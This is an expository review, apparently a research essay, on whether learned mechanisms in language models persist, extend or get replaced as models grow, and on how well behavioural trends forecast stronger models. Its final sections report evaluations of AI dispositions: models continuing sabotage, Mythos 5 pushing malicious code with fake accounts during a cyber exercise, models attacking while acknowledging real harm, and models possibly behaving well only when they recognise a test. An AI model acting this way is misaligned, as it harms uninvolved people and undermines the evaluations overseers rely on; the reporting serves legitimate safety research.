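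Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, which a head stops performing once it has learned the more effective function vector mechanism. The second is that these heads do both, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided. The first doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores, and the second doesn't easily explain why function vector heads with low induction scores are so important. Ablating heads in a finished model can't show whether function vector heads need induction heads to form, but disabling induction heads during training would.

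Olsson and colleagues suspected that other composition heads might form during the same abrupt change and matter more than induction heads in larger models. Other heads did turn out to matter more for few-shot learning, but they became prominent much later. A separate warning in the paper was more accurate. It said the case for induction heads was stronger at the time of the abrupt change than at the end of training, because much could change afterwards while the paper's measure stayed constant.

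### Strong heads that matter little, and larger models that need them more

Finding strong induction heads in a new model does not show how much the model depends on them. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen the heads deliberately. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters either on ordinary text alone or on ordinary text mixed with short, repeating random sequences, with the same amount of compute for both. In the two smaller sizes, the repeated sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but the sequences did not reliably improve few-shot learning at any size. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising words.

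Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. Scores on the simple tasks fell by 15 to 23 per cent in the models trained on ordinary text, but by only 5 to 15 per cent in those also trained on forward copying. The extra training may have produced several heads that can replace one another. Some of these figures are noisy, since disabling random heads raised the score of the smallest model trained on ordinary text by 17 per cent. Sabry and Belz also didn't exempt function vector heads, so their results are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt.

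Kapl and colleagues found that a model's reliance on induction heads also depends on how developers build it. They compared three models that each apply 36 layers and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. The second, a "grown" model, began training with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third, a "looped" model, runs one block of eight layers twice.

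When the researchers disabled many induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one on both measures of in-context learning. Disabling function vector heads still harmed few-shot learning more in all three models. Yin and Steinhardt's main finding therefore held, but model size did not determine the share that induction heads contribute.

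Greater ability also did not go with less reliance on induction heads. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary one on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. Someone who had studied the four-layer model could have predicted which heads would supply most of the induction in the grown one, because the developers had copied them from the smaller model.

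## Whether capability gains replace learned mechanisms or extend them

When a model becomes more capable through longer training or greater size, rather than through copied layers, an old mechanism may disappear or change function.

Suppose a weaker model completes 90 per cent of repeated surnames correctly, and disabling its induction heads cuts this to 20 per cent. With the heads intact, the model usually fails when the first name is misspelt. The same experiment on a stronger model could have any of four results.

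| Outcome | What the stronger model does | Result of disabling its induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | It completes surnames with the same kind of heads. | Accuracy falls to about 20 per cent again. |
| Extension | It does the same, and a new mechanism handles misspelt names. | Accuracy on correctly spelt names falls to about 20 per cent. Disabling the new mechanism harms only misspelt names. |
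| Replacement | It completes surnames with another mechanism. | Accuracy stays near 90 per cent. Disabling the other mechanism makes it fall. |
| Shift in balance | It uses both mechanisms, in new proportions. | Accuracy falls part of the way, say to 60 per cent. Disabling the other mechanism also lowers it. |

Backup mechanisms complicate these tests, so the researcher may have to disable both mechanisms at once or hold the later layers at their original activations. Another good test is to use prompts on which the two mechanisms would produce different outputs. If a text introduces a Marie Oduya, an induction head predicts "Oduya" after the next "Marie", while a mechanism that uses names stored in the parameters might predict "Curie".

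Whether a mechanism has persisted also depends on what was originally claimed about it. If the claim was about the mechanism's function, it has persisted even if it has moved to another layer, as factual recall may have done in Qwen2.5.

### Why finding a mechanism is not enough

A stronger model can contain a mechanism that no longer affects its behaviour. Training changes a parameter mainly when the change lowers the loss. If later layers stop using an attention head's output, altering the head no longer affects the loss, and training may leave it roughly as it was. Weight decay would shrink the head's weights, though this could take a long time. Another mechanism may also have started to use the same head for something else.

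Yin and Steinhardt's results for few-shot learning showed that high induction scores do not rule this out. To establish that a mechanism persists, a researcher has to show that the behaviour still depends on it.

### The case for extension

If a more capable model keeps what a weaker one learned and adds to it, findings about the weaker model remain true but become incomplete. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory with this consequence in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. The smooth fall follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by about the same factor.

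The theory makes three assumptions. Models learn discrete skills, called quanta, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm, and a model either has a skill or lacks it. Models learn the most useful skills first. Finally, the frequency with which predictions need each skill follows a power law, so the probability that a prediction needs the *k*th most common skill is

*p*_k ∝ *k*^−(α+1)

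Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that the loss is *b* without the skill and *a* with it. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has an average loss of

*L*_n = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*p*_{n+1} + *p*_{n+2} + …) ≈ *a* + constant × *n*^−α

The last step replaces the sum over the missing skills with an integral. For example, let α = 1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Predictions then need the most common skill 61 per cent of the time, the second 15 per cent and the tenth 0.6 per cent. A model with ten skills lacks the skill needed for 5.8 per cent of predictions, so its loss is 0.058. A model with 100 skills has a loss of 0.006, about a tenth as much. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same power law in model size. Real curves are much flatter. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, so ten times as many parameters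 reduce the loss by only about 17 per cent.

One test of the theory used an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network received 100 bits and had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions was odd or even. Extra bits indicated which subtask applied, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a fairly definite network size, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory was less accurate for training time, predicting an exponent of 0.29 when the measured exponent was about 0.45.

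The evidence from language models is weaker. On some tokens, the Pythia models' loss dropped at a single model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if predicting those tokens takes several skills. Michaud and colleagues also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped them by how training on each would change the model's parameters. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, against an expected −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, so the analysis doesn't cover induction heads.

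According to the theory, a stronger model has every skill of a weaker one, plus some that predictions require less often. This is close to an assumption, because the theory's equations have no term for a skill that a model loses or starts to perform in another way. The loss curves could not reveal such a change either. If a larger network solved the odd-or-even task by a new method and got every answer right, its loss would be the same. The theory's fit to the data is therefore better evidence that abilities survive than that mechanisms do. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might completely change what networks learn, and leave this question to studies of the networks' internals.

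Later work has mostly questioned how the theory accounts for the pace of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps, as it did on the artificial task. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, but the paper does not present it as a full description either. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from assumed barriers to learning, whereas Michaud and colleagues assumed the power law itself. Neither objection is evidence about whether old mechanisms survive.

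### Methods that give way to others during training

The best evidence for replacement comes from following networks through training, as when the modular-addition network replaced its memorised answers with rotation. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer succession of methods in two-layer transformers. The transformers were trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the network had to infer those probabilities from the sequence itself.

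Suppose a chain with two symbols has produced A B A B A B A. Counting single symbols gives B a probability of 3/7, or 43 per cent, of coming next. Counting what followed each earlier A gives a better estimate. B came next all three times, so after adding one to each symbol's count to allow for the small sample, the probability is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent.

The networks first gave every symbol the same probability. For a long time after that, their predictions were close to those from single-symbol counts, and then they switched quickly to pair counts. By the end, the first layer attended to the preceding symbol and the second to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in an induction circuit. One-layer networks never made the switch. When each symbol depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer used counts of single symbols, then pairs,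 then triples.

The single-symbol method seems to have slowed the learning of pair counting rather than helped it. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains for which single-symbol counts are useless, the networks learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, they also found that both methods use the same parameters with different values, so a network that learns to count pairs overwrites the earlier method.

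Memorising chains would not have helped these networks, because every sequence came from a new chain. As *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, this setup assumes unlimited data. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues instead used a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains. Their networks could memorise the chains and identify which one had probably produced a sequence, which Park and colleagues call retrieval, or rely only on counts from the sequence, which they call inference. Each approach can use single symbols or pairs of symbols, so there are four possible algorithms.

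Two tests distinguished the algorithms a network might be using. The first shuffled a sequence, which should harm only an algorithm that uses pairs. The second checked whether the network's predictions for an unfamiliar chain were closer to the training chains than to a random set of other chains. If they were, the network was using retrieval. Networks trained on few chains relied on retrieval, and those trained on many relied on inference. With an intermediate number of chains, a network could move to inference and then back to retrieval during training. With 64 chains, the return began after about 1,000 training steps. It improved predictions for the training chains but worsened those for new chains.

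A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly, and one algorithm often replaced another through a gradual shift in the weights. Park and colleagues could also fit the weights using only sequences from the training chains and then predict how performance on new chains would rise and fall, which the loss on the training chains did not reveal. However, they inferred the weights from the networks' outputs and had only preliminary evidence from inside the networks, so careful behavioural study deserves as much credit for this success as the study of mechanisms.

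### In-context learning that appears and then fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar reversal on another task. The transformers received eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the prompt. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels instead. To measure copying, the researchers replaced the labels with randomly assigned 0s and 1s, which made the memorised labels useless.

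The ability to copy appeared and then faded while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the fading because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the ability had peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. A penalty on large parameters, similar to weight decay, seemed to prevent the fading for as long as they trained, and using more kinds of character slowed it. They did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay the fading in those models.

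*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigates why copying fades, using a two-layer network without MLPs. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label. By the end of training, the network had memorised each character's label but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The paper calls this context-constrained in-weights learning.

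Swapping the two labels in the prompt shows which method the network is using. Copying gives the swapped label, while the later method gives the label memorised in training. The network mostly gave the swapped label early in training and the memorised label at the end. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The researchers then gave earlier checkpoints the finished network's second layer, and the behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the behaviour stopped changing. So the second-layer heads that had worked as induction heads remained almost unaltered at the end. The first-layer heads, however, had stopped attending to the preceding token, and the circuit as a whole now did something else. A researcher who recognised the old second-layer heads in the finished network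 could wrongly conclude that copying had persisted, but a prompt with swapped labels would expose the mistake.

This shared layer also helps explain why copying appeared. On data that only copying could solve, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the second layer from the finished network was already in place. Copying had originally formed fast because the network was also building that layer for the other method. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for rivals that also cooperate, as these two methods do.

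A simple mathematical model captures this relationship:

loss = (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α × *C*

*E*₁ is the error of copying and *E*₂ is the error of the later method, and both errors depend on the shared part. *C* is a penalty for having both versions of the first layer at once, α sets its strength, and μ is a small disadvantage of copying. If μ is above zero, the loss reaches zero only when the later method is perfect and the first-layer part needed for copying is gone. Copying can form first because it is faster to learn, but it eventually disappears. If μ is zero, either method can bring the loss to zero, and the one that is faster to learn stays.

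Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying was at a disadvantage because the prompt contained a different drawing of the character from the one to label. When they used the same drawing for both, copying persisted in the two-layer network. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, so the explanation from the smaller network correctly predicted the effect of the intervention on the larger one. The 12-layer test was less decisive because copying fades much more slowly in that network and had not completely disappeared even with different drawings.

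On this account, a mechanism is at risk of being replaced when another one achieves a lower loss on the same inputs and needs the same parts of the network. A model cannot recall "Vantongeren" from memory if the name never occurred in its training text, so the mechanism for copying unfamiliar names should be fairly safe. Recall is more likely to replace copying for famous names.

### Several mechanisms for arithmetic

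Experiments on networks trained on a single artificial task may exaggerate how much new mechanisms replace old ones, because researchers designed the task to have competing solutions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied arithmetic in four language models trained on ordinary text, with about 6 to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many such neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158.

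In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for the model to answer correctly, and 91 per cent of these neurons fit a simple pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent. The model still answered most of these prompts correctly, partly because neurons for other patterns also made the right answer more likely.

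Nikankin and colleagues then followed Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model through training, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, neurons with the same role in the finished model accounted on average for 79 per cent of what the heuristics contributed to accuracy. The other heuristic neurons gradually stopped mattering. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so a separate mechanism is unlikely to have contributed much. This is good evidence that a mechanism can persist and grow in a real language model, although another mechanism could have formed and disappeared before step 23,000.

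*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, very differently. It reports that these models and Llama3.1-8B represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models turn the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, much as in the Clock algorithm. To test this in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and patched in the activation for a number from another. The real activation raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34, and a reconstruction from the line and circles raised it by up to 7.21. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles.

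The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 can be described equally well as following a simple rule or as reading the circle that repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J mostly respond at the same four periods as the circles. They think Clock may be only one of several methods, because the position of the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They also say models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

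In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a summary of this research, reports that the model uses parallel paths. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a component that responds when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. This component determines only the last digit, so other components have to determine the rest of the answer.

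When several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, a stronger model can come to rely more on one of them without losing the others. Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristics were important in both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which is evidence that they persist across a nearly ninefold increase in size. To detect a shift in reliance, researchers would also need to compare how much the heuristics contribute to each model's answers.

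### Whether training is a fair guide to size

Most of this evidence for replacement comes from following one network through training, but a forecaster often wants to know about a larger model. Michaud and colleagues' theory treats the two cases alike, because more training and more parameters both let a model learn more skills from the same list, in the same order. This fits one result from Pythia, where function vector heads took over from some induction heads during training and also mattered more in larger models.

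Small experiments give conflicting answers. In the 2023 study by Singh and colleagues, copying faded more slowly in wider networks, and adding layers had no consistent effect. In this respect, a wider network resembled an earlier checkpoint of a narrow one. Park and colleagues found the opposite. Making their network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for pair-based inference from 64 to 1,024, so with 256 chains the narrow network could learn inference but the wide one would keep relying on retrieval. Greater width therefore favoured retrieval over inference, as longer training did with an intermediate number of chains.

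Singh and colleagues suggest that a wider network has more room for both mechanisms, so they interfere less, while Park and colleagues suggest that it has more room to memorise, so memorisation takes over sooner. Both explanations are plausible, and both effects could occur in a language model. Their relative strength probably depends on the data.

A later checkpoint inherits mechanisms from earlier ones, so it may well contain some that are no longer used and others that now serve a different purpose. But a larger model that starts from random parameters has to form every mechanism itself. If one of the small model's mechanisms isn't useful to the larger model, it may never form, or may form and fade early in training.

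A larger model may also use one mechanism where a smaller model uses several. Anthropic reports that larger models share more circuitry between languages. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated each time. If a smaller model uses separate circuits for English and French, a finding about the English circuit could still describe the function correctly in a larger model but be wrong about which components perform it and how many languages depend on them.

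A direct comparison would measure how much each mechanism contributes at many checkpoints in models of several sizes. This would show whether the mechanisms' contributions in a large model match those in a smaller one after the same amount of training, at the same loss, or at neither point. Public families such as Pythia already provide suitable checkpoints. Anyone training a new series would have to choose settings such as the learning rate carefully for each size, because poorly matched settings could change which mechanism dominates. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that theory has begun to guide how such settings are transferred from small models to large ones.

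## How well behaviour alone has predicted stronger models

Developers routinely forecast a large model's pretraining loss without knowing anything about its mechanisms. They train a series of small models, plot loss against size or training compute, and extend the curve. Suppose that models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters have losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.56. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by a fifth, so the forecast for 10 billion parameters is 2.05. Researchers call a regular relationship like this one between size and loss a scaling law, and the quanta theory is one attempt to explain it. The forecast would be the same whether the models copied surnames with induction heads or in some other way.

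### From loss to test scores

Most people care about loss only as a sign of what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the two correspond closely when models learn from the same pretraining data, even if the models differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This strongly supports projecting from behaviour, since models with different architectures may well use different circuits. But developers change the data from one model to the next, and reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss, as with the three Claude Sonnet models mentioned earlier.

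Forecasts for a particular task are less reliable. Researchers often transform the scores so that the trend should form a straight line, then extend the line. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. Some of the other 61 per cent may still be predictable because they follow a curve of another shape, but a forecaster would have to know the shape in advance.

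Combining many tests seems to improve predictions. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models instead of training a new series. A few numbers per model summarised its scores on many tests, and model families differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. The method used simpler tests to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. It also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning.

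A curve that fits many model families is like a sample of jade that includes both jadeite and nephrite, because it covers models that may have different mechanisms. But Ruan's study came out in May 2024, four months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so it could not include any.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps in performance were a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the answers.

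Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.1 per cent of the time. This rises to 3 per cent at 70 per cent accuracy per token, and to 35 per cent at 90 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy per token has risen steadily. A forecaster who had recorded accuracy per token could have predicted the improvement without looking inside any model.

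This explains some jumps but not all of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the problem's difficulty. A larger model can learn a circuit that doesn't fit into a smaller one, much as induction heads need a second layer in an ordinary transformer. In this case, researchers can work out how deep a model must be from the circuit, but not from the failures of shallower models.

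The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, when models are trained with different seeds, some have the ability and others don't. The average over many runs then rises gradually with size, so it can be predictable even if the result of a single run is not, but a developer usually trains only one model at the largest size.

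Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve and can be predicted from small models, so the original definition of emergence was too pessimistic about at least some of them. But a forecaster has to choose the right score before the larger models exist, which is harder than finding a smooth curve afterwards.

### Trends that turn round

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which this happened. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of these tasks, and performance on six of them began to improve again at larger sizes. Adding one solved example to the prompt made every downward trend flat or U-shaped.

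One suggested cause is a distractor, an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. In the earlier example of Marie Oduya, a small model might copy "Oduya", a mid-sized one might answer "Curie" from memory, and a large one might have learned when to ignore its memory. Someone who saw only the small and mid-sized models would forecast further decline. If they knew that two mechanisms compete, they would have a reason to doubt that forecast, but they still wouldn't know at what size the trend reverses.

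Improvement with size can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that performance on a prompt injection test, in which a model should ignore instructions hidden in a text, first rose with model size and then fell. The paper also discusses a task on which GPT-4 appeared to reverse a downward trend, but questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors. Any extrapolation from behaviour faces this problem, because it requires deciding which models belong on the curve.

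### Recent forecasts and their outcomes

Most AI tests are useful for only one to three years before the best models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale to compare models over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137. At that rate, the highest score would be about 167 in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is about half a year of progress above that projection.

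The forecast looks much worse from an earlier starting point. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Extending the older trend from o1-mini would have given a forecast of little more than 150. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Haavelmo's relation between a car's pedal and its speed has the same weakness, since it holds only until someone changes the engine.

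Two sets of published forecasts show how well people have predicted AI progress. Epoch AI compared the median answers in a survey about 2025 with the outcomes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed forecasts from a panel he had joined in August 2025.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2025, survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
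| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), end of 2025, survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026, Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026, Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026, most of the panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

The forecasts that missed by a wide margin were too low. The survey also underestimated performance on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Todd did better on task length, forecasting six hours, which seemed on track in October.

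Todd blames the low forecasts on two mistakes: aiming halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one after it, and thinking in percentage points, when a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

A rough calculation shows how much the scale matters. FrontierMath scores were 2 per cent before OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) therefore rose about 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69. Another 34-fold rise would give odds of about 23, or a score of 96 per cent, at the end of 2026. The same method gives only 60 per cent if it starts from o3's score of 24 per cent. Nobody could have made this calculation in August 2025, because the year's final score was still unknown. With hindsight, both answers beat 32 per cent, but they differ by 36 points.

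Forecasts about mathematical research were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, partly from expecting a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This belief about how models reach their answers made the forecast worse, but nobody had established it by experiment, so we can infer little from its failure about mechanisms that researchers have tested.

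### Capabilities and dispositions

All these forecasts concern capabilities, the things a model can do. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways, such as refusing a dangerous request or staying within the limits of a task. Developers try to make each model more capable than the last, which helps keep capability trends going in one direction, but their methods of shaping dispositions change from model to model.

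A model's disposition can distort measurements of its capabilities. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says it often tests dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed, because a refusal would count as a failure. It did not do this for Claude Opus 4.1 on one virology task, and that model scored lower as a result. A forecaster who plotted the scores would have seen an apparent drop in ability that came from the model being less willing to answer.

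Tests of dispositions show less regular trends. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Claude models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

Larger differences appeared after an incident in July 2026. During UK AISI cybersecurity exercises with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

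In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
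|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their written reasoning supports different forecasts. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 could overcome the practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the higher rates in OpenAI's later models. Written reasoning is an output, so a forecaster could have seen this risk from better behavioural evidence, without studying the models' internals. But the reasoning may not reflect a model's real reasons.

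A model's answers about an action turned out to be a poor predictor of whether the model would take it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would cause real harm. So behaviour in one setting can fail to predict behaviour in another, even when the model stays the same.

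### Good behaviour and recognising a test

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but the possibility that the exercise was a test of alignment also appeared much more often in their written reasoning. It appeared in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

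Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *a* its attack rate when it recognises them and *b* its attack rate when it doesn't. The rate that researchers observe is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Suppose a model never attacks in a test it recognises, so *a* is zero, and researchers observe an attack rate of 1 per cent across all the tests. If the model recognises half the tests, then *b*, its attack rate when it thinks the situation is real, is 2 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, *b* is 100 per cent.

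The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a stronger model. If training has lowered *b*, similar training will probably make the next model behave well outside tests too. If *r* has risen instead, it may well rise further as models become more capable. Test results would then keep improving even if behaviour outside tests stayed the same or got worse.

Recognising a simulation can also raise a model's attack rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful in a real exercise. Its attack rate could therefore overestimate how often it would really attack, while the low rates for newer Claude models could be underestimates. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

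Estimating *b* from the runs in which a model never mentions a test could be misleading, because the model may recognise a test without saying so, and that recognition can keep it from misbehaving. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading a model's internals indicated unspoken suspicion of being tested in about 29 per cent of Mythos Preview's transcripts.

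### Suppressing the recognition

A more direct method is to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and they became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Anthropic suppressed these features by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations or subtracts one as the model runs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often, and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

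In those cases, at least part of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the suppressed features. It is less certain whether the behaviour depended on recognising a test. A feature for suspicious content could also make a model wary of real fraud, so suppressing it might make the model careless in general. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would show whether any disturbance of that size does the same damage, but not whether the original features represented suspicion of a test or of a crime.

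Finding no change would also be ambiguous. The model might have a stable disposition to behave well, or it might represent the test somewhere else, like the backup components that hide the effect of an ablation.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognition was not the main cause, because the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use and gave it no way to tell that they were tests. This argument is good for those situations and needs only behavioural evidence, but it is less reassuring about extreme scenarios such as blackmail, which are hard to make realistic.

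How much test recognition affects behaviour can also differ between a model and its successor. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour. A higher rate of recognition therefore does not show that recognition causes the good behaviour, and researchers would have to repeat the suppression experiment on each new model to find out.

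## Which consideration dominates when the target is more capable

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a new model only once that model exists. Before then, a forecaster who knows the mechanism behind a behaviour has to decide how much the knowledge is worth. Let *r* be the probability that the mechanism is still present in the stronger model and still governs the behaviour there. Let *a* be the probability of the behaviour if it does, and *b* the probability if another mechanism has taken over. The stronger model then shows the behaviour with probability

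*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

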